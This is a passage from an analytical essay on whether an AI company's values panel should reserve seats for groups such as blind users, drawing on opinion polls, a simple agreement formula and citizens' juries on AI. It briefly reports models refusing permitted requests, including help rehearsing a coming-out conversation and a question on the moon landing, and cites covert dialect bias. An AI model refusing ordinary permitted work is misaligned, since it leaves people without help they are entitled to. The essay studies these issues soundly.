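A simple model makes this more precise, though it is only an illustration and comes from no study. Suppose a question has a yes-or-no answer, and a share p of the group and a share q of outsiders say yes. Two random members of the group agree if both say yes or both say no, which has a probability of p² + (1 − p)². A random outsider agrees with a random member with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). The gain from a descriptive representative is the first probability minus the second:

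p(p − q) + (1 − p)(q − p) = (2p − 1)(p − q)

The factor 2p − 1 depends on how united the group is, and p − q depends on how far it differs from outsiders. Since the two are multiplied, a group that splits evenly gains nothing, however much outsiders differ from it.

Suppose blind and sighted people are asked whether the model should mention the scar on a stranger's face. If 80 percent of blind users and 40 percent of sighted people say yes, a randomly chosen blind representative agrees with a blind user 68 percent of the time and a randomly chosen sighted one 44 percent, a gain of 24 percentage points. If the shares are 55 and 45 percent, the gain is only 1 point. If they are 60 and 90 percent, the sighted representative does better by 6 points, because 90 percent of sighted people agree with the blind majority, while a randomly chosen blind representative has a 40 percent chance of being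 in the minority.

The gain is at most the gap between p and q. If outsiders also choose one of their own, the two sides' gains add up to 2(p − q)². A gap of 10 percentage points then produces a combined gain of only 2 points, while a gap of 40 points produces 32.

The model gives a blind user who cares intensely about the scar the same weight as a sighted person who has never thought about it. It also leaves out noticing and persuasion, which were most of what Carol Moseley-Braun contributed to the debate on the Confederate flag patent. So the formula tests only whether a representative can consult her own reactions and expect her group to share them.

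### Party, age, gender, class and race

Surveys differ on how much AI divides the parties. In 2023, 59 percent of Republicans and 46 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. By June 2025, the shares were 50 and 51 percent, according to Anderson and Bishop's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025). In October 2025, Eom and colleagues similarly found that 47 percent of Republicans and 49 percent of Democrats thought AI was very or extremely risky for society, and they call AI "a relatively nonpartisan issue".

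More recent polls show a partisan gap. NBC News (2026) surveyed 1,000 registered voters from February 27 to March 3, with a margin of error of 3.1 percentage points. Republicans split evenly, with 33 percent positive about AI and 33 percent negative, while 20 percent of Democrats were positive and 56 percent negative (Smith, 2026, *Poll*). In April, 53 percent of Republican voters viewed AI favorably and 61 percent of Democratic voters viewed it unfavorably, according to Fox News' *Meta's $600B AI investment could reshape jobs and America's workforce*. The questions differ, and a person can worry about a technology while liking it. But Democrats' concern had been growing since 2021, so at least part of the new gap is probably real.

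Age divisions have changed even faster. In 2023, 42 percent of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 59 percent of those aged 50 to 64. By June 2026, the share had risen to 55 percent in the younger group and fallen to 47 percent in the older one, according to McClain and Park's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). A company that reserved a seat for a young adult in 2023, hoping to balance its worried older members with an enthusiast, might have ended up with another worried member. The American pattern may also be unusual. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi's *Concern and excitement about AI* (2025) found that across 25 countries, older adults were particularly likely to be concerned, as were women, people with less education and people who use the internet less often.

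Even within the United States, the direction of the age gap depends on the question. In the NBC poll, negative feelings exceeded positive ones by 44 points among voters aged 18 to 34. Soon afterward, Blue Rose Research (2026), a Democratic-aligned pollster, asked 6,594 people whether they were optimistic about AI's future development. The same age group was the most optimistic, by 47 percent to 36. Perhaps many young people dislike AI as it is but expect it to improve.

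Women are somewhat more negative about AI than men. Gottfried and colleagues found that 33 percent of women expected AI to affect them personally for the worse and 17 percent for the better, compared with 27 and 29 percent of men. The gaps are wider when gender is combined with other characteristics. In the NBC poll, women under 50 were net negative by 41 points, while men over 50 were net positive by 2.

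People with more money and education expect more benefit from AI, but they don't necessarily think it is safer. In Gottfried and colleagues' survey, 34 percent of upper-income adults expected to benefit personally, compared with 17 percent of lower-income adults. Eom and colleagues found that 48 percent of college graduates considered AI very or extremely risky for society, the same share as among people with no more than a high school education. A panel of lawyers and engineers could therefore overestimate how much a model would help poorer users, but its members may judge the dangers much as those users do.

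White adults were more likely than the other racial and ethnic groups surveyed to expect harm from AI, contrary to what a history of distrust might suggest. Gottfried and colleagues found that 43 percent of white adults expected AI to harm society over the next 20 years, compared with 36 percent of Hispanic, 35 percent of Black and 24 percent of Asian adults. Asian adults remained more optimistic after adjustments for gender, age, income and education. In Blue Rose Research's survey, Black respondents were optimistic by 47 percent to 33, while white respondents without a degree were slightly pessimistic. People can expect good things from AI and still not trust the company that makes it.

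The table applies the formula to some of these results. "No" covers every other answer, including "not sure". Each gain shows, in percentage points, how much more often a group's members would agree with a fellow member than with someone from the other group.

| Statement | First group | Second group | Gain for first | Gain for second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is advancing too quickly (Gottfried and colleagues) | Women, 68% | Men, 58% | 3.6 | −1.6 |
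| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | Democrats, 80% | Republicans, 58% | 13.2 | −3.5 |
| I have negative feelings about AI (Smith) | Democrats, 56% | Republicans, 33% | 2.8 | 7.8 |
| AI will affect me for the better (Gottfried and colleagues) | Lower income, 17% | Upper income, 34% | 11.2 | −5.4 |
| AI will affect me for the better (Gottfried and colleagues) | Black adults, 20% | Asian adults, 41% | 12.6 | −3.8 |

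Belonging to the same group makes fairly little difference to how often two people agree about AI, even when the gap between groups is newsworthy. A woman would agree with a random woman about the speed of AI 56 percent of the time and with a random man 53 percent. On regulation, a Republican would agree slightly more often with a random Democrat than with a random Republican, because most Republicans also think the government has done too little. The largest gains in the table from being matched with someone in the same group are about 13 points, which is meaningful but still leaves many disagreements within each group.

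The only figure in these polls relevant to the devout believer's seat is that 52 percent of Catholic voters told Fox News they viewed AI favorably. With p at 0.52, the gain could not exceed about 2 points, whatever everyone else thought. Catholics could split differently over what a model should tell a widower about heaven, since liking AI has little to do with that question.

### Beliefs about who gains and who loses

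People with similar levels of concern about AI could still have different ideas about what it will do. In *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* (Public Opinion Quarterly, 2026), Borwein, Magistro and colleagues examined what 6,056 Americans and Canadians thought AI would do to consumers and workers. Respondents said, for example, whether they expected AI to raise wages, reduce hiring, and replace workers or complement their skills. The researchers then used latent class analysis to group respondents by the overall pattern of their answers.

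*Mapping the Mindsets* (Magistro, 2026) describes the four resulting types. Complementers think AI will enhance what people can do, substituters think it will replace workers, skeptics doubt it will have the effects others promise, and uncertains don't know. Substituters were much more willing to support taxes on automation, heavy regulation of AI and limits on immigration. More optimistic people preferred policies that help workers adapt, such as retraining (Dolan, *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, 2026). These beliefs also matched how people voted. Borwein and colleagues conclude that the public already divides over AI along partisan lines, and that politicians could easily exploit this.

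The Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey of June and July 2026 supports the idea that general questions hide disagreement. It asked what effect AI would have on the country over the next ten years, and then about its effect in particular areas. The figures below are percentage-point gaps between groups in the share who expected a negative effect. Heavy users had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, and non-users had not used it at all.

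| Area | Democrats minus Republicans | Under 30 minus 65 and over | Non-users minus heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| The country overall | 5 | 17 | 25 |
| Jobs | 16 | 19 | 1 |
| Environment | 21 | 32 | 8 |
| Education | 13 | 22 | 18 |
| Accuracy of online news | 12 | 20 | 8 |
| Children's safety online | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| Privacy and data security | 9 | 8 | −1 |

The parties differ by only 5 points on AI's overall effect but by 16 on jobs and 21 on the environment, where AI is part of older disputes. The survey included only 213 people under 30 and 253 non-users, so gaps of less than about 10 points in the last two columns could easily be due to chance.

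But Borwein and colleagues' survey dates from November 2023, when Republicans were the more concerned party. Democrats have since become the more negative party in several polls, so any link between party and concern about AI in 2023 was not very stable. The substituters' preferences also fit neither party well, since Republicans more often favor limits on immigration and Democrats more often favor regulating business. The Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans’ Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace* describes a new project by Magistro that will survey 2,000 people in each of four waves over 18 months. No existing dataset tracks these beliefs over time.

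Some party differences also reflect where people work. In *The Politics of AI*, Bloom and Makridis (2026) report that 30.1 percent of Democrats and 25 percent of Republicans frequently used AI at work in early 2026, but that the difference became insignificant once they adjusted for education. The exception was people's perceived risk of losing their jobs to AI, on which the parties were indistinguishable through 2025 but 4.2 points apart by early 2026. That fits Borwein and colleagues' warning, though the gap is still small.

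Political operatives are looking for ways to use these worries. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), a critique by the technology-policy think tank ITIF, points out that Blue Rose Research's survey tested which messages about AI increased support for Democrats. But campaigning doesn't have to divide the parties. Between the Annenberg Center's spring and summer surveys, opposition to building data centers locally rose from 57 to 69 percent among Democrats and from 39 to 54 percent among Republicans, narrowing the gap slightly.

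The evidence suggests that party predicts opinions about jobs, the environment and regulation better than it predicts general worry about AI. Party may also matter when a model judges something political. Liu and Moore (2025) showed people imaginary cases in which an AI system had detected possible prejudice in contexts involving LGBTQ+ rights or environmental protection. Participants' trust in the system and willingness to act on its verdict depended partly on how well the case fitted their existing political and moral beliefs. If the AI panel discusses how a model should answer a question about abortion, the company will probably learn more from the panel members' politics than from their gender.

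The traditional groups mostly agree on several matters closer to the panel's usual work. At least 55 percent of every group in the table expected AI to harm children's safety online. More than 70 percent of Democrats, Republicans, men and women said they did not trust AI to make ethical decisions, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See AI’s Promise. They Just Don’t Trust It*. But as the bullied teenager's case showed, such agreement does not always settle what a model should do.

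### What people want from a model

Evidence about how people judge particular replies is more useful to the panel than evidence about their general attitudes. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, trained a language model to predict how individuals would answer questions on which people reasonably differ, such as whether a comment is hateful. They varied the information the model received about each person: none, demographic characteristics, a sample of the person's earlier ratings, or a "value profile", a short description of the person's values that another model had inferred from those ratings.

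Earlier ratings generally improved the predictions most. Value profiles kept more than 70 percent of that improvement on each of the four large datasets. Demographic characteristics usually helped only a little, even when the model received all of them. The exception was a survey of American political opinions, where political affiliation was highly predictive and demographics improved the predictions more than value profiles did.

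Sorensen and colleagues also grouped people by their value profiles. For ratings of toxic language, knowing which of just two groups a person belonged to predicted their answers better than knowing their country did. One group had a high tolerance for offensive language, and the other reacted strongly to negativity and possible harm. With four groups, each contained a similar mix of people from every demographic category. On the political survey, by contrast, the method separated most liberals from most conservatives without data on anyone's ideology.

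This is a serious problem for choosing the AI panel's members by group. If the panel had to decide how strictly a model should avoid offensive language, the company would learn more by asking candidates to rate 20 sample replies than by asking about their race or gender. It could then appoint people who disagreed. The comparison somewhat favors past ratings, since they came from the same task that the model had to predict. The results are also averages over many items, so they could miss a group that differs sharply from the rest on only a few of them.

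People's own descriptions of what they want from AI suggest the same thing. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analyzed instructions that 1,500 people from 75 countries wrote for an imaginary AI model. Truthfulness was the most common request, but only 49 percent mentioned it, and they meant different things by it. Some wanted expert consensus with sources, some wanted every side of an argument, and a few wanted unpopular claims that they thought political correctness had suppressed. An engineer and a believer who both asked for a truthful model might want quite different answers about heaven.

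Some requests directly conflicted. Of the 15 percent who mentioned whether a model should seem human, 57 percent wanted it to, 33 percent did not, and the rest had mixed feelings. One person wanted a model that spoke like a real person, while another found the idea "very creepy". Of those who mentioned restrictions on content, 65 percent were in favor and 23 percent against.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found modest differences between groups. Men were about 12 percentage points less likely than others to ask for warmth or helpfulness, after adjustment for other characteristics. People with a graduate or professional degree were about 11 points more likely to ask for truthfulness. Some regional differences were larger. Respondents from Germanic Europe were 21 points more likely to ask for prudence, such as admitting uncertainty, and those from the Nordic region were 19 points more likely to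 want customization. But the researchers tested many characteristics without prior hypotheses, so some of these differences may be due to chance. It would also be unsafe to put them into the formula, because someone who doesn't mention warmth may still want it.

### Disability, language and dialect

Surveys are poorly suited to finding the groups whose needs differ most. Blind people make up a small part of any general sample, and none of these studies reports their answers separately. People who don't speak English are often missing. Gottfried and colleagues' figures for Asian adults represent only English speakers, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale studied English-speaking online workers, and Sorensen and colleagues wrote their value profiles in English. Findings that demographics predict little may be partly due to who took part.

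Dialect is a plausible exception. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite a 2024 study in which Hofmann and colleagues found that language models made covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect. People whose dialect triggers such decisions share an obvious interest in stopping them, but that shared interest is a poor guide to their other preferences. Two speakers of the same dialect might disagree about whether a model should reply in it, because one would find this friendly and the other would feel mocked.

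The link between membership and need is clearest for disability. Almost every blind user would presumably want a chart to come with a description in words, and nearly all sighted people, if asked, would presumably agree that a model should provide one. With p and q both close to 1, the formula gives a gain of almost nothing. But a sighted panel might discuss charts for an hour without anyone raising the question. A blind member is most useful in cases like this, and the formula does not count that benefit at all.

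One person in Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's study objected to refusals and warnings because a model had declined to help rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent. Transgender people may disagree as much as anyone about how strict a model should be in general, but someone with that experience could tell the panel about a use its members might never have imagined when writing a rule against hurtful language.

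### Heavy users, displaced workers and AI companions

The old divisions predict little about many of these questions, so experience with AI may matter more. In the Annenberg Center's summer survey, 54 percent of non-users and 29 percent of heavy users expected AI to harm the country. Under the formula, heavy users gain 10.5 points from a fellow heavy user, while non-users gain only 2 points from a fellow non-user because non-users are almost evenly split. People who already disliked AI may have avoided using it, so the gap doesn't prove that using AI changes people's views. On jobs and privacy, heavy users were about as worried as everyone else.

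Heavy users hardly need a reserved seat on the panel, since the company's staff and professional contacts presumably include many of them. Non-users are much less likely to get onto the panel, although AI models affect them too. A man who has never used a chatbot may still apply for a job with an employer that uses one to sort applications. He might ask why the model should rank him at all, which daily users could easily forget to ask.

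Workers who have lost jobs to AI would be another new group, though these surveys measure only the fear of losing one. In February and March, 29 percent of adults told the Annenberg Center they were somewhat or very worried about losing their job or hours to AI. Among those aged 30 to 49, the share was 44 percent. An illustrator who has lost her commissions could say something specific about whether a model should imitate a living artist's style on request. Her experience would matter less when the panel turned to the case of the bullied teenager. She might also have more to say than the politicians who speak for workers in general. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 1,100 local politicians in Canada and 5,510 of their constituents, and found that the two groups differed systematically in how they expected AI to affect firms, consumers and workers.

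People attached to an AI companion may have the strongest claim of the three. Gottfried and colleagues found that a tenth of American adults, and a fifth of those under 30, used chatbots for emotional support. A smaller share used them for companionship, with no difference between men and women. Reserving seats by gender would therefore do little to bring such people onto the panel, and a seat reserved for a young adult would usually go to someone who doesn't use chatbots this way.

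Suppose the widower now talks to the model every evening, and the panel has to decide whether the model should remind him that it isn't a person, or suggest that he call his daughter. Another churchgoer might know what he believes about heaven but not how such a reminder would feel late at night. Someone who had relied on a chatbot after a death might know how it would feel. He might also tell that person how often he talks to the model, which he would probably be too embarrassed to tell the lawyer. People like him could therefore face both difficulties that Mansbridge describes, an interest they haven't worked out and a reason not to speak openly, without belonging to any group that a company would normally think to represent.

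## Have citizens' juries on AI raised concerns that experts had missed?

Citizens' juries on AI have so far mostly raised concerns that experts already had, although hardly any of these exercises could have shown otherwise. Organizers often hope that residents chosen by lottery will notice things that specialists overlook. A lottery might pick, for example, a widower who talks to a chatbot every evening, whereas a company choosing members for its AI panel would probably never reserve a seat for someone like him.

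### What a fair test needs

If the company convenes a jury on how the model should describe photographs, its engineers, lawyers and ethicists should first write down every problem they expect. Without that list, any of them can say afterward that a juror's point was obvious. The company should also keep a full record of the discussion, because a concern that one juror mentions once may never reach the final report.

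A concern the experts missed might still have occurred to any thoughtful layperson. To find out, the company could put the same question to a blind jury and a sighted jury. If only the blind jurors complain that the model describes the pictures on a menu before the prices, their experience probably explains the complaint. If both juries complain, the company may need more laypeople on its panel, but the result gives it no reason to reserve a seat for a blind person.

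None of the following exercises meets all three requirements.

| Exercise | Members and time | Record of what experts expected | Record of what members raised | Way to trace a concern to a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss assembly, 2025 | 40 people, four days | Six harms listed in a survey | Final proposals, word for word | None |
| Belgian panel, 2024 | 60 people, three weekends | Existing EU law | Final report and two observers' notes | None |
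| Brussels jury on electricity | 20 people chosen, three days | Partial: the organizers' instructions | Transcripts and surveys | None |
| Anthropic's online exercise, 2023 | 1,002 people, about 34 votes each | The company's existing principles | Statements and votes | None |
| British biometrics council, 2020 | 50 people, about 60 hours | Earlier research and a survey | Published summaries and quotations | Partial: separate workshops |

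### Swiss and Belgian residents on AI in general

In November 2025, the Swiss university EPFL held a citizens' assembly on AI for the country's French-speaking region. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organizers wrote to 7,000 residents. Of these, 734 answered a survey and 177 volunteered. A weighted lottery picked 40, who spent four days deciding which issues AI raised and what society and politicians should do about them. They agreed on 20 proposals.

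The survey had asked how worried people were about six possible harms. Malicious uses such as hacking came first, with 81 percent very or extremely concerned, followed by deepfakes (realistic fake images and recordings) at 77 percent. The others were loss of privacy, AI that becomes too powerful, job losses and biased decisions. This list is a reasonable record of the harms the organizers expected, and many of the proposals address one of them. But members also wanted a label to certify that a human had made something. And they wanted more public money for sports clubs, scouts, theater and similar activities, so that people would keep meeting in a world that members feared would become "all-AI".

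The proposal about human contact is the closest this assembly came to raising an unanticipated concern. But experts may already have considered a topic that a six-item question left out, and dependence on chatbots was a familiar worry by 2025. The proposal also has no obvious link to any group's experience, since almost anyone can imagine losing human company. Experience might have mattered more on unemployment, but very few of the 40 members were out of work. No government had commissioned the assembly, and the center describes the proposals only as a basis for further discussion.

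Belgium's panel had more official backing, because the government organized it while holding the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU. According to the Belgian presidency's report, *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), the government wrote to 16,200 people, received 1,170 positive replies and drew 60 members by lot. They met over three weekends between February and April 2024. Their task was to say how AI should develop in Europe, what risks and opportunities it brought, and what European leaders should focus on over the next five years.

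Two of the members' complaints came closest to identifying something policymakers had missed. Members thought calculations for climate goals "completely overlooked" AI's environmental impact. They were also surprised that the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, treated deepfakes as low risk, and wanted them classed as high risk. Press Club, a media center in Brussels, published an announcement that singled out the same two concerns as ones EU policies did not sufficiently address.

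Lawmakers had already considered deepfakes when they put them in a risk category, but the panel's members disagreed with them about how serious the problem was. The experts who spoke to the panel may have prompted this objection. Petit and Oleart (2026), who observed all three weekends, report in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* that the speakers in the first session were mostly positive about AI, with deepfakes a notable exception. Members also seem to have picked up some of their environmental evidence during the panel. They mention learning that one online video, viewed 14 billion times, had used as much energy as all the households in Ghent use in a year.

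The complaint about deepfakes came too late to change the AI Act, because EU negotiators had agreed on the law in December 2023, before the panel first met. The organizers presented the results to politicians, civil society groups and technology companies in May 2024, according to AGE Platform Europe's *AGE joined citizen debate on artificial intelligence at the BeEU final event*. FPS Foreign Affairs, the Belgian ministry that ran the panel, said the members' vision would inform Belgian and European policy, but Petit and Oleart doubt that the organizers ever meant the panel to serve a concrete policy purpose.

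### Whether organizers get the answers they expect

Petit and Oleart think the Belgian panel produced familiar results because of how the organizers ran it. The questions assumed that AI would keep developing. The reading list included books by the president of Microsoft and the head of its AI division. Of the more than 40 experts, most came from research, consulting or business, and none came from trade unions or the civil society groups most critical of the AI Act. When members seemed very critical of AI in the early sessions, the organizers changed the speakers for the last session to "re-balance" the discussion.

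A panel member may notice a gap in the organizers' material but have little chance to discuss it. After a talk on AI and defense, one member remarked that speakers often mentioned the war in Ukraine but not Israel's use of AI against Palestinians. A moderator interrupted and called on someone else, although the speaker later acknowledged the point briefly. People who have read only a panel's final report can't know how many other concerns were cut short like this.

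The finished report fits this account only partly. Petit and Oleart say the members gave little attention to AI's environmental implications, but one of the report's nine key messages is about them. Members also called the power of a few AI companies a danger to democracy, suggested exploring a universal basic income, and asked for a separate panel on the economy. An organizer who only wanted support for existing policy is unlikely to have chosen those passages. But these ideas were familiar too, so the organizers' influence can't fully explain why the panel raised little that was new. People who have a few days to think about all of AI will probably start with what they have already heard about it.

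The Swiss assembly's host may have influenced it somewhat. The main expert speaker was a professor at the EPFL AI Center, which organized and partly funded the event, and members recommended lasting public funding for AI research, naming EPFL as an example. They may well have been right, and they rated the center's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. Still, an assembly hosted by a different institution, such as a hospital, might have recommended spending the money on something else.

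Pop Stefanija and Heyman (2026) criticized the methods of their own citizens' jury in Brussels, which they describe in *Deliberating the algorithmic future*. They asked residents to consider an imaginary AI system that would share out electricity during a shortage. The jurors had to decide which households should get priority, which values the system should respect, and under what conditions anyone should use it. About 100 people volunteered after online and street campaigns, and the organizers chose 20 by a lottery balanced for demographic characteristics. Only 14 came to the first eight-hour session, 12 to the second and nine to the third.

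The concern furthest from the jury's official task was that perhaps nobody should use AI for this at all. One juror complained in a questionnaire that there had been "no debate about if AI is necessary". But the researchers had anticipated the question and told the facilitators to discourage it, because their project was about AI. So the objection appears in the published article but not in the jury's recommendations.

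The jury recommended seven principles, including fairness, privacy and transparency. Pop Stefanija and Heyman admit that the list looked much like those that experts write without consulting anyone. A more specific principle was that the system should not cut off anyone's supply without checking their situation first. Someone who relies on a breathing machine at home might think of that immediately, but so might anyone who had just spent a day deciding which households should lose power. The jury's records don't link the idea to a particular experience.

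Jurors also had no experience of the system, because it did not exist. They kept asking what data it would use and how it would decide, and the researchers had no definite answers. This limits what the Brussels jury can tell us about reserved seats, because a blind person who has used an AI model every day for a year can report experiences that nobody on that jury could have had.

Pop Stefanija and Heyman know of only a few other juries on AI. Some of these considered how much accuracy people would give up for better explanations of an AI system's decisions, including in medicine. Jurors given that task can show how they weigh two concerns that experts already have, but they have little opportunity to raise new ones.

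### Letting the public write a model's principles

Anthropic's 2023 experiment, in which members of the public wrote an AI model's principles, most closely resembles the work of the company's panel. It used Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model learns to prefer responses that follow a written list of principles. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) report that they recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable entries, leaving 275 statements.

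The researchers chose statements for their support across groups of participants, not just their overall popularity. Polis sorted participants into two groups by how they voted. The researchers estimated the share of each group that agreed with each statement and multiplied the two shares to get a score. They took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution. The cutoff was 0.723, so a statement with 90 percent support in one group and 85 percent in the other would be included, with a score of about 0.77, but one with 95 and 70 percent would score about 0.67 and be left out.

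Anthropic's own constitution records what its staff already considered important, so comparing it with the public's version is a better test for new ideas than most juries provide. About half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on presenting every side of an issue. It also had a principle favoring responses that were "understanding of, adaptable, accessible, and flexible to people with disabilities". Anthropic's version discouraged discrimination but had no specific focus on accessibility.

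This principle is the clearest example in any of these exercises of the public adding something that a developer had left out. It is weaker evidence for reserved seats. The researchers did not select participants by disability, so it is impossible to tell whether the principle drew on a disabled person's experience. Most nondisabled participants who voted on it must also have agreed with it, or it would not have reached the cutoff. The principle is also too general to settle whether a model should mention the scar on a stranger's face.

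Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, and tested whether each fell back on stereotypes when a question didn't contain enough information to answer it. The model trained on the public's principles was less biased on all nine characteristics tested, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability. The two models did about equally well at language and mathematics. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, the public's model explained why scientists think it was real, while the other refused to answer.

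The experiment shows that changing the principles in a constitution can change the model. The disability principle may have caused the improvement on disability, but many other principles differed too. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how well a model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how far such models follow any particular principle.

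The researchers screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with friends or family, because pilot tests without that filter had produced poor data. This would exclude many of the non-users whom a company's panel is already likely to miss. The firm that recruited participants could not supply data on race. Participants voted online on short statements and did not question experts or argue face to face, so nobody could ask the person who raised disability what they meant.

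Participants also did not decide what the model should do when two principles conflict, which would be most of the panel's work. The researchers removed the statement that AI should report illegal activity because the model had no way of reporting anything. Some models can now send emails, so a company might want to know what the public thinks about such reporting.

Participants in OpenAI's 2025 exercise also worked alone. Anthropic's 2026 talks with clergy and scholars allowed discussion, but neither company combined a random sample of the public with several days of deliberation.

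*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that Anthropic's 2023 process involved a kind of majority rule. The scoring method protects a large minority if its members vote alike often enough for Polis to group them together, but it does little for a small one. Suppose people of a minority faith make up 5 percent of each of two voting groups and all reject a statement that everyone else accepts. The statement would score 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and easily qualify.

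### How a lottery misses small groups

A different problem for a jury that meets in person is that it may include nobody from a small group. If a group makes up 2 percent of the population, a random panel of 40 has about a 45 percent chance (0.98^40) of including none of its members, and only about a 19 percent chance of including at least two. The panel would need 149 people to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one.

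Relying on volunteers can make a small group even more likely to be left out. In Switzerland, only 177 of the 7,000 people who received a letter offered to take part. If members of a 2 percent group volunteered half as often as everyone else, they would make up about 1 percent of the pool. A random panel of 40 from that pool would have a 67 percent chance of including none of them.

Organizers can respond by oversampling, which means giving some people a higher chance of selection than others. The Belgian organizers sent half their letters to people in less favorable economic circumstances, because they less often agree to join panels. The organizers also aimed to give a third of the seats to people aged 16 to 25, many of whom could vote in European elections for the first time that year, and they exceeded that target. But only ten of the 60 members had a lower secondary education or less,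 when the target was 22 percent, or about 13.

Oversampling does little harm when a panel only deliberates. A random draw would usually put fewer than three blind people on a panel of 40, but three could describe different experiences without outvoting anyone. If the panel votes, organizers can report the oversampled group's votes separately or give them less weight. As with quotas, someone still has to choose which characteristics to oversample, and the people picked by lottery won't be accountable to others in their group.

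### Separate sessions on biometrics

Only one of these exercises also gave particular groups their own meetings. In 2020 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, set up a council on biometrics, the use of faces, voices, fingerprints and other physical traits to identify or categorize people. A recruitment agency found 50 people from a broad mix of backgrounds, according to the institute's *How to make a Citizens’ Biometrics Council* (2021). They deliberated for about 60 hours in total on what is or isn't acceptable in the use of biometrics, starting in Bristol and Manchester and finishing online because of the pandemic.

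The organizers included more people from ethnic minorities, disabled people and LGBTQ+ people than a proportional sample would have. They also set up a separate group for each of these communities, with help from charities and support groups. The groups met once before the council to influence its design and once afterward to review its findings. Some members also sat on the council, so they could explain to others what their group had discussed.

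The comments in these workshops were far more specific than most of those from the general panels. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Making visible the invisible* (2020) quotes someone in Brighton who feared airport scanners because "My body will tell you I'm trans whether I want to or not." Another person there asked what would stop officials from linking biometric checks to medical records, since some countries refuse entry to people with HIV. In Manchester, someone pointed out that voice assistants often fail people with speech impairments. In Bristol, a parent of a young Black son said their family's dealings with the police made them reject any new technology of this kind.

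The parent's remark fits Mansbridge's account of distrust, and it may have been easier to say among people with similar experiences. But the organizers did not ask the same people to speak in a mixed group, so we can't tell whether they would have been less candid there. The workshops also don't show that the experts had missed these problems. The Ada Lovelace Institute held the workshops because earlier research and its own survey had already raised significant concerns. In 2018, for example, the researcher Os Keyes published a paper on what automatic gender recognition means for trans people.

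The question about HIV is perhaps the best candidate for an unanticipated concern. It depends on knowing about certain countries' entry rules, which a person with HIV has a strong reason to learn and most other people do not. An immigration lawyer might still have thought of it. If the organizers had written down their expectations before the workshops, it would be easier to judge whether they had anticipated the question.

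The council made 30 recommendations, which got more attention than most panels' do. In November 2022, the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data regulator, asked 30 of the council's members to comment on its plans for biometrics guidance. Ada Lovelace Institute's *Listening to the public* (2023) reports that they met online three times, for a total of just over five hours. Most thought the regulator had taken their concerns seriously. But 25 of the 29 who answered said binding rules mattered more than guidance, and many still wanted new legislation. In May 2025, the UK still had no single law on biometrics, according to Biometric Update's *Ada Lovelace Institute questions legality of facial recognition in UK*.

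The more specific concerns are harder to trace. In its account of the 2022 meetings, the Ada Lovelace Institute mentions neither HIV nor trans travelers, but it did address accessibility. After seeing videos of a system that used people's hands, one member said, "I've got no chance because my fingers aren't straight." The institute later suggested that the regulator encourage organizations to offer an alternative to people who can't use a biometric system.

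Someone without a disability could have made the same point, and a good designer should have. But the member noticed the problem when they saw the videos, more than two years after the first workshops. If the company consulted disabled users only once, before its panel began work, it would miss objections like this. A disabled member who attended every meeting could raise them whenever an engineer showed the panel something new.

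## Does selecting members by group cost competence or accountability?

Reserving seats for particular groups usually does little to reduce representatives' competence, but it can leave them with nobody to answer to. Critics have mostly worried about competence. The political theorist J. Roland Pennock wrote in 1979 that "No one would argue that morons should be represented by morons", and according to Mansbridge, theorists who reject descriptive representation often repeat some version of the remark.

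Mansbridge sees some merit in Pennock's objection to choosing legislators by lottery. Many elected politicians have spent their adult lives learning the work, and voters choose among them partly by ability. A random draw would probably produce legislators with less skill, and perhaps less commitment to the public good. Mansbridge's experience of New England town meetings suggests to her that a random sample of citizens would make a plausible assembly, though not an ideal one. But lawmaking for a nation takes considerable talent and practice, so she thinks the losses from replacing elected legislatures with lotteries would be too great.

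Selectors can still choose the ablest member of a group for a reserved seat. Any extra requirement narrows the choice a little, as does a rule that representatives must have lived in their district for five years. Mansbridge expects almost no loss of talent if many people share the characteristic and the group is absent for reasons unrelated to its members' ability to do the job. Her argument fails if the group is absent because its members would do the job worse.

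The smaller the group, the more ability the panel is likely to lose by reserving a seat for it. Suppose 1,000 people apply for the ten seats on the AI panel, the company ranks them by ability, and blindness has no bearing on the ranking. If n of the applicants are blind, the average rank of the best blind applicant is 1,001/(n + 1). With 100 blind applicants, that is about tenth, so reserving a seat changes very little. With 20 it is about 48th, and with five about 167th. The person ranked 48th out of 1,000 is probably still very able, but Mansbridge's reply is clearly safer for women than for small groups. The company could reduce the loss by looking harder for blind applicants and by paying members properly, since a warehouse packer can't take unpaid days off to advise an AI company. Mansbridge suspects that low salaries and fund-raising keep far more talented people out of American politics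 than attention to ethnicity or gender ever would.

The cause of a group's absence can be harder to judge. If blind people are missing from the panel because the company recruits through its professional contacts, their absence is not evidence that they lack ability. But unjust exclusion from a role can also keep people from gaining the experience it requires, which affects how well they do the job, at least at first.

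### Politicians before and after gender quotas

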